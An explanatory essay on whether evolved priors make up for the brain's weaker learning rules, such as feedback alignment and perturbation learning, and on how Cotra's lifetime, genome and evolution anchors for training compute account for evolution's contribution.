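# Do evolved priors make up for weaker learning rules in the brain, and does brain lifetime compute therefore understate the cost of matching human learning?

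## What weaker credit assignment and evolved priors mean

Brains and artificial neural networks both learn by changing the strength of connections. These connections are synapses in a brain, where one neuron acts on another, and numbers called weights in an artificial network. Engineers train today's large networks with backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates exactly how each weight affects the network's error. Synapses probably don't receive such an exact signal, yet people learn well from much less experience than the networks need.

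Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples, each a question paired with its answer. A child who asked a question every three seconds, day and night, would need about a year to collect as many. Zador grants that children take in an enormous amount of raw sensation, so the gap is in labelled experience. Language shows a similar gap. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, compares the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that current language models often train on with the 100 million words of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition whose training data is meant to match what a person learns from.

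One explanation is that evolution gives children's brains a good start, which may make up for a poor learning rule. If it does, the computation a brain performs in one lifetime leaves out evolution's contribution, and could understate how much computation an artificial network would need to match human learning.

### Credit assignment in a three-layer network

Credit assignment means working out how much each synapse or weight contributed to an error, so that it can change in the right direction. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to asking which moves won or lost a game of chess.

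The simplest case that shows the difficulty is a three-layer network like the one in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016). Weights W₀ connect the input x to a hidden layer h, and weights W connect h to the output y. The error e is the target minus the output, and training should reduce the squared error.

The second set of weights, W, is easy to correct. Each weight joins a hidden neuron to an output neuron whose error can be measured directly, so its change is proportional to that error times the hidden neuron's activity. The first set, W₀, is harder to correct because hidden neurons have no specified target. Backpropagation sends the output errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. The change to W₀ is proportional to (Wᵀe)xᵀ, where e is the vector of output errors, x is the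 input and Wᵀ is the transpose of W.

Suppose a hidden neuron connects to one output with weight 2 and to another with weight −1. The first output is 0.5 too low and the second is 0.2 too low, so the neuron's share of the error is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Because this is positive, more activity in the neuron would have helped, and backpropagation strengthens its connections from the inputs that were active. (If the neuron responds nonlinearly, its share is also multiplied by the slope of the response.) Deeper networks repeat this step one layer at a time. The result is the gradient, which shows how to change all the weights together so that the error falls fastest.

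A brain may be unable to do this. Sending the error back requires the values 2 and −1, which belong to synapses at the far end of the neuron's output fibre. This difficulty is called the weight transport problem, a name that *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) traces to Grossberg in 1987. Chemical signals travel backwards along the fibre, but orders of magnitude too slowly. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that a second pathway for errors would need to match the forward one synapse by synapse, which the brain's two-way connections are not thought to do. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* adds two more obstacles. Backpropagation alternates between a forward and a backward phase, which is trivial for a computer but awkward for living tissue. It may also need information from distant neurons, while a real neuron has access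 only to its neighbours.

### Three families of approximate rule

An approximate rule is one whose weight changes only roughly follow the exact gradient. The usual measure of its quality is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the rule's weight change and the downhill direction of the gradient. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. A rule with any positive alignment lowers the error if its steps are small enough, but very slowly when the alignment is near 0. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define approximate rules more narrowly and put purely local rules in a separate class. The broader definition is more useful for a comparison with backpropagation, since any departure from the gradient can impair learning.

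**Random feedback.** Feedback alignment, introduced by Lillicrap and colleagues, sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. If the return weights were 0.5 and 1 instead of 2 and −1, the hidden neuron above would receive a signal of 0.45 instead of 0.8, which has the right sign but the wrong size. Other errors would produce a signal with the wrong sign at first, but the forward weights gradually come into rough agreement with the random ones.

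**Perturbation learning** makes a small random change to a weight or to a neuron's activity, measures the resulting change in total error, and multiplies the two changes to estimate the slope. It needs no return path, but it needs many trials. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025), the number of trials needed to reach an alignment of 0.95 grew in proportion to the number of weights when the changes were made to weights, and to the square root of that number when they were made to neurons.

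**Local rules gated by a broadcast signal.** Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues describe three-factor learning rules in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018). When the sending and receiving neurons are active together, they leave a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace. A third factor, such as a burst of dopamine, turns the trace into a lasting change. The change equals the trace times the third factor, which in the basic version has the same value for every neuron. Backpropagation fits the same formula, except that each neuron receives its own value of the third factor.

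Under random feedback, the feedback matrix shapes every change to the first set of forward weights. Those weights determine the hidden activity, which in turn enters every change to the second set. This is how the forward weights come to agree with the feedback weights without any synapse having access to another's strength. In Lillicrap and colleagues' simulations, the angle between the feedback signal and the one backpropagation would send began near 90° and shrank, though never to zero. The same network learned only slowly from a single reward shared by all neurons, because each neuron's contribution becomes harder to pick out as the number of neurons grows.

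None of this proves that the brain's learning rule is weak, though the case below for a stronger rule rests on models and arguments. Quanta Magazine describes predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and which can come very close to the exact gradient if it has time to settle. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a model of cortical circuits that carries out backpropagation. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, goes further and argues that any adequate theory must have the neocortex approximate a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm.

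*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to direct evidence. Mice learned to control two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each, and the experimenters report teaching signals in the neurons' input branches that were tailored to individual neurons. This counts against a purely broadcast signal, but it does not show that the signals equal the gradient, and a learning rule can be specific to each neuron and still be poor. The claim that the brain's learning rule is weak is best treated as a working assumption, because there are good reasons to believe it but no one has demonstrated it.

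### What evolution could supply

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees the data. Zador's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but 42 fits the data just as well, because a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then take any value at the fifth. A learner restricted to straight lines predicts 10 immediately, and that restriction is its inductive bias. Every learner has one, since no method does well on all possible problems. A bias helps only when it suits the problem, and evolution had a long time to fit animals' biases to the world they live in.

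An evolved prior is an inherited inductive bias. The first kind is wiring and the starting strengths of the connections. The human genome is far too small to list every synapse, so it must encode rules for growing them. Zador notes that the cortex seems to reuse similar circuits for quite different tasks. Engineers do something similar by hand when they build a convolutional network, whose wiring applies the same detector across a whole image.

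Innate circuits are more specific and do their job with little or no practice. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of mice reacting to a looming shape and newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Many such circuits leave room for learning. When rat pups first explore an open space, cells in the hippocampus begin to fire at particular locations, so the tendency to form a map is innate but the map itself is learned. Some innate circuits also produce teaching signals for other parts of the brain. For example, the dopamine system responds when an action turns out better than expected.

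The third kind is the developmental schedule, which is the order in which senses, brain regions and abilities mature, and so the order in which experience becomes available to them. A colt walks within hours of birth, while people stay immature for years. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. His strongest cases of innate behaviour come from spiders, squirrels and mice, and applying them to what a person learns at school requires a further argument.

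Biologists and machine-learning researchers describe evolution and learning as two nested loops. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime, and the outer loop is the slow search across generations, in which each new individual begins again with a slightly different inheritance. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a small working version in which a compact "genome" network generates the starting weights of a larger one. They ran both loops by gradient descent for speed, so their system does not model how evolution searches.

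What does the outer loop improve? Grimmer derives an answer from a simple model of childhood in which every failure at a task carries some risk of death. The chance of surviving childhood is the product of the chances of surviving each step, so its logarithm is a sum:

M = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + …

Here θₙ is the brain's connection strengths after n steps of learning, and L is the logarithm of the chance of surviving at that stage. Selection on M rewards competence throughout learning, so it favours both a good start and fast learning. A search that scored only the adult would reward neither, as long as the adult turned out well.

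Grimmer also estimates that, at 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, the people in a single line of descent have heard about 730 billion words, which is in the range of a large language model's training data. The comparison is loose because evolution works only through who survives and has children, and far less information than the words contained can have reached the genome that way.

In Grimmer's scheme, the outer loop can adjust the learning rule as well as the starting point, so evolution may have improved the brain's learning rule instead of making up for a bad one. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues lean towards this view in *Backpropagation and the brain*. In a passage that Yuan (2020) quotes in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, they think it likely that evolution would favour getting as close as possible to the gradient.

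### The two claims

The first claim is that evolved priors compensate for a weaker learning rule. Here, that means the priors help the brain's approximate rule more than they would help backpropagation, so that the gap between the two shrinks.

The second claim is that lifetime compute therefore understates how much computation a network trained by backpropagation, without the evolved priors, would need to match human learning. Lifetime compute is the estimated computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood. A common central estimate is about 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations).

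Evolved priors may make up for the brain's weaker learning rules, and lifetime compute may understate the compute needed to match human learning, but either claim can hold without the other. The table below shows this with invented compute figures, in arbitrary units, for reaching the same level of skill. Lifetime compute corresponds to the column for the brain's rule with priors, and the first column of figures gives the compute the artificial network needs.

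| Case | Backpropagation, no priors | Backpropagation, priors | Brain's rule, no priors | Brain's rule, priors | Claim one | Claim two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors are very strong and help the weaker rule more | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | True | True |
| Priors help the weaker rule more, but not enough | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | True | False |
| Priors help both rules equally | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | False | False |
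| Brain's rule is as good as backpropagation | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | False | True |

In the second case, priors cut the brain's disadvantage from tenfold to fourfold, but the brain still uses twice as much computation as the artificial network would, so lifetime compute overstates the computation needed to match human learning. In the last case, the brain's learning rule is no weaker, and the brain needs half the computation because it inherited a better start. Priors could matter a great deal even if O'Reilly is right about the neocortex.

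Two things complicate any real figures. First, as Grimmer notes, engineers already choose architectures and starting weights that make learning easier, and where those choices serve the same purpose as an inherited prior, the artificial network has less to make up. Second, a child who needs few examples may still perform a great deal of computation on each one, so the scarcity of labelled data in childhood is not enough to infer how many FLOP learning takes.

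The first step is to check whether existing estimates of lifetime compute already allow for evolution, so that the allowance isn't counted twice. The second is to estimate the loss from a weaker learning rule, because without a loss the priors have nothing to make up for. The genome's capacity then limits how much information the priors could contain. Experiments on innate wiring, teaching circuits, developmental timing and childlike training data can test whether priors of that size make up for the loss, and a compute figure has to wait for their results.

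## What estimates of brain lifetime compute already allow for evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a widely used estimate of lifetime compute. TAI is transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To forecast when someone could afford to train such a system, Cotra made six estimates of the computation that training would take. Each starts from a biological quantity, which she calls an anchor, and assumes the algorithms of 2020. The lifetime anchor gives the smallest estimate.

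### From brain activity to 10²⁴ FLOP

A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity, and Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She notes that counting from conception would make no material difference.

Estimates of the brain's computing speed are very uncertain. Cotra takes hers from a report by Joe Carlsmith, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives the range of estimates he mentions as 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Over 32 years, that becomes 10²¹ to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so even a thousandfold correction for evolved priors would be small next to that uncertainty.

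The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes roughly from counting signals in the brain. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Cotra cites Carlsmith for a rate of about 0.1 to 2 signals per second at each. That makes between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second, and a computer needs at least one operation to imitate each signal. A brain with a worse learning rule or no innate circuits would get the same figure if it had as many synapses and they were as active. The 32 years do depend on evolution, because a child without inherited priors might take much longer to become a capable adult, or never become one. So 10²⁴ FLOP is the compute used for learning by someone who already has the priors, and it excludes the compute needed to find or replace them.

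### The 1,000-fold shift

Cotra doesn't expect an artificial network to learn as cheaply as a child. She multiplies 10²⁴ by a factor whose median is about 1,000, which gives 10²⁷ FLOP, and she has four reasons:

1. Networks already need more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.
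2. A network that performs more computation per second usually has more parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and more parameters need more training data. Making the network ten times as expensive to run therefore makes it about a hundred times as expensive to train.
3. Human products compare badly with natural ones. A brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that they tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what they cost to make. Cotra thinks that training a network is more like making something than running it.
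4. Babies may have "baked-in priors" from evolution, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, of physics or of the structure of language.

Cotra says she chose 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", and she doesn't assign a separate number to any of the reasons. Her distribution around the median is also very wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000).

Her remarks on priors cover only the case where giving a network the brain's priors is fairly easy. She expects this to take "somewhat more computation", because researchers might need some trial and error to work out how to build the priors in, or the network might need a fixed amount of extra learning at the beginning to catch up. But the claim that lifetime compute is too low concerns a network that has to do without the priors, which could take a great deal more computation.

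The size of the difference depends on how evolved priors help. If a network without them needs an entire human lifetime's worth of computation to catch up, the total only doubles, from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the priors instead reduce the computation needed at every stage of learning by a factor of ten, a network without them needs 10²⁵ FLOP, and its disadvantage lasts throughout training. Grimmer's model, in which selection favors fast learning as well as a good start, gives some reason to expect a lasting advantage.

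Cotra's reasons also overlap somewhat. GPT-3 may have needed 100 lifetimes of text partly because it had none of a child's priors. If so, separate allowances for the extra data and the missing priors would count the same handicap twice. Adding an allowance for priors to the 10²⁷ figure would also double count, because that figure already includes one of unknown size. Anyone who wants to estimate the effect of priors separately should therefore start from 10²⁴.

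Cotra also adjusts the lifetime anchor for what companies had and hadn't achieved by 2020. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP, and she argues that if that were enough for a transformative system, some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore rules out everything below 10²³ and discounts values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removes about 30% of the anchor's probability and raises its median by a factor of ten, to about 10²⁸ FLOP, but the increase isn't an allowance for what a child inherits.

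Later systems have used more training compute than the unadjusted figure. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, about 20 times lifetime compute, and GPT-4 was not transformative in Cotra's sense. With the methods of the time, 10²⁴ FLOP was evidently not enough to train a transformative system, but this doesn't show whether the reason was missing priors, unsuitable data or a poor architecture.

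Even with the shift, Cotra gives the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She sees two ways it could be right. A network far smaller than the brain might be enough, if it could train on problems that give feedback within seconds. Or researchers might build a large network that learns as efficiently as a baby, which she says could involve building in priors such as intuitive physics and a readiness to learn language. She therefore treats priors both as a reason to raise the estimate and as something engineers may have to supply before the estimate applies.

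The shift also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of how the forecast turned out, puts algorithmic progress at about a factor of 3 per year, while Cotra had assumed about 1.3. At a factor of 3, progress would cancel a 1,000-fold disadvantage in a little over six years. This suggests that much of the 1,000 reflects the state of engineering in 2020 rather than a fixed difference between brains and computers. Some of the progress may consist of engineers finding substitutes for evolved priors. It doesn't follow that networks now learn with as little compute as children, because the rate comes from frontier AI systems and varies greatly with the task.

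Cotra (2022) has since shortened her timelines. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* puts the chance of transformative AI at 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the change were the speed of recent progress, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the possibility of training on tasks with quick feedback. The change was not based on a new estimate of what evolution contributes.

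### Does the shift count inefficiency twice?

One objection to the shift is that the comparison with manufactured products counts the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is already a translation from neurons into computer operations. A computer that performs 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule needs 200 kilowatts to run at that rate, while a brain needs about 20 watts, so after the translation the computer already uses 10,000 times as much power as the brain. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human products are generally less efficient than natural ones would raise the computer's requirement to 200 megawatts.

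This is a good objection to an extra allowance for hardware. But training can also be inefficient because an algorithm learns too little from each example, and converting neurons into FLOP doesn't account for that. The objection would remove this part of the shift too only under the stronger assumption that engineers will find and use the brain's own learning algorithm. A computer running that algorithm on similar data should learn about as much from each example as a brain does.

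The full argument rests on four assumptions: that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people are able to understand it, although nobody does yet, and that somebody will eventually work it out. All four are provisional and presented without evidence, so the argument shows only what would follow if they were true.

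If they are true, the right factor may be well below 1. Simulating a brain in detail takes more compute than its algorithm needs, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes more compute than multiplying two numbers. For example, some circuits in the nervous system produce a rhythm by passing activity around a loop of neurons. An engineer who needs the rhythm can replace the loop with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. But rhythm generators are easy to simplify because their function is simple and well understood, and nobody knows how much of the cortex could be simplified so drastically.

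Even if the argument succeeds, it is about the compute needed to copy the brain. An engineer who copied it would presumably copy the architecture and innate teaching signals too, and so would get much of evolution's contribution without extra compute. Lifetime compute could overstate what such a copy needs and still understate what a network trained by backpropagation without those priors needs. The argument also fits poorly with the idea that brains have a weak learning rule, because it treats the brain's algorithm as worth copying.

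### Estimates that charge for evolution

Two of Cotra's other anchors include the compute needed to rediscover what evolution found. Both assume that a transformative system needs some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning from few examples, and that training has to discover that ability.

The genome anchor sets the number of trainable parameters equal to the size of the human genome in bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The network still performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain, because the idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains. Each training example covers between 1 and 32 years of experience, typically about 5, because testing whether a system learns well over years takes years. One five-year example takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the lifetime compute of a human brain. Cotra's median estimate for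 all of training is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, enough for roughly two billion such examples.

She doubts that researchers could soon design a network like this, because it would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, while present networks perform between 1 and 100. She also tries the idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the compute needed, training a network to pick up new video games quickly would take about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or $2.25 million at 2020 prices, and she thinks somebody would have done it by then. She finds it more plausible to use the genome as a rough guide to how much of the training data must cover long stretches of time, and gives the anchor a weight of 10%.

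The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first ones appeared. Cotra multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at any moment, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The 10²⁵ comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 10²¹ are alive at once, and she assumes each performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. The seven billion human brains of 2020 together perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, but human brains have existed for only a tiny fraction of that time.

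Cotra gives this anchor a weight of 10% and says she spent the least time on it. She thinks people could search more efficiently than natural selection did, because populations were probably far larger than the search required and survival is a noisy signal of an animal's abilities. She still leaves the figure at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for what it omits, such as evolution before neurons existed.

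Her three remaining anchors carry 65% of the weight and allow for missing priors, but not separately from other factors. They assume a network that needs about ten times as much compute to run as the brain, and estimate how much data it would need by extrapolating from existing networks, none of which starts with the priors a child inherits. Their medians run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long each training example has to be. The gap between these figures and 10²⁴ doesn't measure how much compute priors save, because the size of the network and the length of the examples differ as well.

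| Estimate | Median, in FLOP | How it treats evolution's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ | The brain has the priors, but they add nothing to the cost |
| Lifetime, after the 1,000-fold shift | 10²⁷ | Priors are one reason for the shift, with no number of their own |
| Lifetime, after discounting affordable amounts | 10²⁸ | The same, with a further factor of ten for market evidence |
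| Three neural network anchors | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | Data needs come from networks that lack the priors |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | Training sets as many parameters as the genome has bytes |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | All nervous activity in evolutionary history counts |

### What evolution spent and what its discoveries are worth

A prior is worth the computation that a particular learner would need in order to do equally well without it. Someone who opens a four-digit lock by trying every code may need 10,000 attempts, but a locksmith who can feel the mechanism might need ten, so learning the code saves the locksmith only ten attempts. Similarly, a network trained by gradient descent may be able to make up for a missing prior with much less computation than evolution used to find it. The 10⁴¹ FLOP estimated for evolution's search therefore doesn't measure the value of the priors, and it doesn't show that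 lifetime compute is too low by a factor of 10¹⁷.

Evolution searched without a gradient to follow, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. Most of the 10⁴¹ operations went into the everyday behavior of worms and other animals and weren't directly part of the search.

Evolutionary computation can be a poor measure of ability, as Cotra's own comparison with AlphaStar illustrates. Training AlphaStar took less computation than ancestral nervous systems performed in a single second. By that measure, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, but it is plainly better than that at StarCraft. AlphaStar is a narrow system, so the comparison can't show how much computation a general learner would need. It does show that engineers can get far more ability than evolution did from the same amount of computation.

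Ahuja and Schmidt collect proposals from critics who object to the 10⁴¹ figure for other reasons. One of them, Nuño Sempere, objects that it leaves out the environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a rerun of evolution would need a simulated world as well as simulated brains. The extra computation depends on how detailed that world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a simulation of the atmosphere would take 4 × 10²⁹. Both are trivial next to 10⁴¹, but neither would simulate an environment for 10²¹ worms. If the environment received as much computation as the nervous systems, the total would only double. That would allow about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, but only 10⁴ for each worm.

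Much larger figures are possible. A blogger called meanderingmoose proposes simulating life atom by atom and arrives at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the estimate includes an unexplained factor of a million for other organisms and the environment, and that one operation per atom per second is probably far too few. Ege Erdil starts from energy instead. He divides the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun by the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit of information, makes large deductions for waste, and gets 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also gives 10⁴⁵ for the evolution anchor, although Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.)

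Ahuja and Schmidt adapt Erdil's method by replacing the theoretical minimum energy per operation with the energy that a human body or brain uses. Their upper bounds are 1.67 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the body and 6.07 × 10⁴⁰ based on the brain, and their best guesses are 1.79 × 10³⁷ and 8.67 × 10³⁷. They warn that converting energy into FLOP this way might be fundamentally flawed.

A selection effect could push the estimate up again. People can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so evolution's success on Earth doesn't show how much computation it would usually take. Erdil thinks this could raise the estimate by a factor of up to a million, or not at all if the important abilities all evolved within the last 10 million years.

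Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution actually used from the computation people would need to repeat it with modern methods, and they note that the critics don't explicitly separate the two. Sempere's objection, for example, applies to repeating evolution, because evolution itself didn't have to simulate its environment. Even exact figures for both amounts would leave open how much computation a child saves by inheriting what evolution produced.

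### Did evolution pretrain the brain or design it?

Another proposal combines the lifetime and evolution anchors. Engineers often pretrain a network on general data and then fine-tune it on a narrower task. On this view, evolution is the pretraining and childhood is the fine-tuning. Evolution might even supply practice data, since waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before a young mammal opens its eyes. Evolutionary pretraining could explain why lifetime compute looks so low next to the compute engineers use, because their networks have to start from scratch. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* similarly argues that if evolution counts as training, then human intelligence took an enormous amount of data and computation, and selection limited only the brain's size and the resources needed to run it.

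Adding the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ to the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ doesn't help, because the sum is almost exactly the evolution anchor and has all the same problems as a measure of value. The proposal is still right that one lifetime's compute leaves out evolution's contribution.

Evolution may also have worked more like a search over architectures, learning rates and reward functions than like pretraining, which changes a network's weights. The cortex would then learn most of its content from experience. For example, a convolutional network and a fully connected one will end up quite different after training on the same images, but choosing the convolutional design isn't pretraining. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related idea, that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning tries to reduce) to train different parts of the cortex.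 Another commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that an inherited architecture is only a prior, which enough data can overcome.

If evolution supplied something like trained weights, a network without them has to use extra FLOP to learn the same things from data. Copying a good design takes much less compute. Once engineers know that a convolutional layout suits images, for example, they can use it in every later network without extra training. So if evolution mostly contributed design, matching its contribution mainly takes research, and 10²⁴ FLOP could be roughly right for engineers who have found an equally good design. Engineers who haven't found one must make up for it with more data and computation, so lifetime compute is too low an estimate for them.

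## Estimating how much learning a weaker rule loses

How much less a weaker rule learns than backpropagation depends largely on how closely its updates align with the gradient. A short calculation converts this alignment into extra training steps.

### From alignment to training steps

Suppose a network with weights w makes an error E(w), and a learning rule then changes the weights by a small amount u. The new error is approximately

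E(w + u) ≈ E(w) + g·u + ½uᵀHu

Here g is the gradient, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights change. *Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) uses the same formula to compare learning rules, because it holds for any small change in the weights.

Assume for now that the curvature has the same value, h, in every direction. If u has length s and alignment a, the error changes by

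−a|g|s + ½hs²

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the penalty for going too far. The best step has length s = a|g|/h, and it lowers the error by

a²|g|² / 2h

Progress per step is therefore proportional to the square of the alignment. A badly aimed step gains less for its length, and it also has to be shorter, because the penalty for length stays the same. If |g| and h are both 1, the exact gradient takes a step of length 1 and lowers the error by 0.5. A rule with alignment 0.5 takes a step of length 0.5 and lowers the error by 0.125, a quarter as much, so it needs about 4 times as many steps. A rule with alignment 0.1 needs about 100 times as many. (These ratios assume that each step removes only a small part of the error, as in most real training. If the curvature really were equal everywhere, the exact gradient could reach the bottom in one step.)

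A crude rule can still be well aligned. Suppose a rule moves every weight in the right direction, but always by the same amount. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the rule's alignment is √(2/π), or about 0.8, and it needs 1.6 times as many steps as backpropagation. If it moves 75% of the weights in the right direction and the rest in the wrong one, and its mistakes are unrelated to the size of the entries, its alignment is 0.4 and it needs about 6 times as many steps as backpropagation. At 60%, it needs about 39 times as many. None of these figures depends on the number of weights.

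### Learning from a single score

Perturbation learning is far less efficient than learning from the exact gradient, because each trial tests only one random direction and produces a single score for adjusting every weight. In a space with n dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. One of these axes can point along the gradient, so the squared cosine between the random direction and the gradient also averages 1/n. Learning therefore takes about n times as many steps.

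A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 output units has a million weights. Perturbing all the weights takes about a million times as many steps as backpropagation, but perturbing the 1,000 output units takes only about 1,000 times as many. Perturbing the units is enough because a weight's effect on the error is its output unit's effect multiplied by the activity of the input.

Werfel, Xie and Seung's *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* reaches the same result by a different method. It calculates exact learning curves for a linear network with N inputs and M outputs that learns to imitate another network from one random example at a time. With the best step size for each rule, each example reduces the error by a fraction of about 1/N for the exact gradient, 1/(MN) when the rule perturbs units, and 1/(MN²) when it perturbs weights. Perturbing units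 is slower than the exact gradient by a factor of M, the number of output units, and perturbing weights is slower by a factor of MN, the number of weights. In simulations with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, where these factors are 25 and 500, the learning curves agreed with the theory.

Averaging several perturbations before each weight change gives a better direction but doesn't reduce the total number of trials needed. With P perturbations of n weights or units, the squared alignment is about P/(P + n), so reaching an alignment of 0.95 takes about nine trials for each weight or unit perturbed. This also explains the square-root scaling that *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* found for perturbed units, since the number of units in networks of fixed depth grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights.

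Changing the size of the perturbations doesn't help much either. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) measured the alignment of such updates in a network with three hidden layers and found it stable for perturbation variances from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Much smaller perturbations led to rounding errors, and much larger ones disturbed the network too much to measure the slope.

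Factors this large rule out perturbation as a way to train a whole brain at once. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, but growing up takes only about 10⁹ seconds. Even at several trials per second, there isn't time for 10¹¹ times as many trials as backpropagation would need. Perturbation is more plausible in a small circuit that learns a single task. Raman and O'Leary describe a proposal that songbirds learn their songs this way, and report that later wiring studies confirmed its predictions about the birds' anatomy.

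### Where the calculation breaks down

Equal curvature is the weakest assumption. Random changes do little harm in directions where the error surface is flat, so if only 1,000 out of a million directions affect the error much, perturbing all million weights may multiply the number of steps by closer to 1,000 than a million. Werfel and colleagues therefore describe equal curvature as "a worst case of sorts". But if the useful direction is nearly flat and the rule's mistakes fall in steep directions, a rule with a given alignment loses more learning than the formula predicts.

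Real training runs show how large the correction can be. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports experiments from a 2023 thesis on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and about 79,500 adjustable numbers. Backpropagation reached 97.4% accuracy after 150 weight changes, which took ten passes through the images in batches of 4,000. Weight perturbation with the same batch size reached about 96.8% near the end of 450,000 changes.

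That is about 3,000 times as many weight changes, while the formula predicts about 79,500 times as many. The comparison is rough because the two accuracies differ and the methods may not always have used their best step sizes. Still, the ratio is lower than the formula predicts, as Werfel and colleagues expected. Many of the weights probably matter little, such as those attached to the nearly always blank pixels at the edge of the image.

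The calculation also assumes that every rule uses its best step size. When Werfel and colleagues gave all three methods the same very small learning rate, they learned equally fast. With steps that small, the random part of each change has almost no effect on the error compared with the part along the gradient. Learning with the exact gradient is faster at its best step size because it stays stable with much larger steps.

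Network size also matters. Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, added neurons to networks already large enough to do a task perfectly, then trained them with a noisy version of the gradient. The larger networks learned faster and ended with less error. But when each synapse also fluctuated randomly and independently, adding neurons beyond a certain point made performance worse.

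A brain might therefore make up for an inexact rule partly by having more neurons than a task needs. This works only if the rule's alignment doesn't fall too quickly as neurons are added, so it doesn't help perturbation learning. The extra neurons also add compute, but an estimate of lifetime compute that counts signals at every synapse already includes it.

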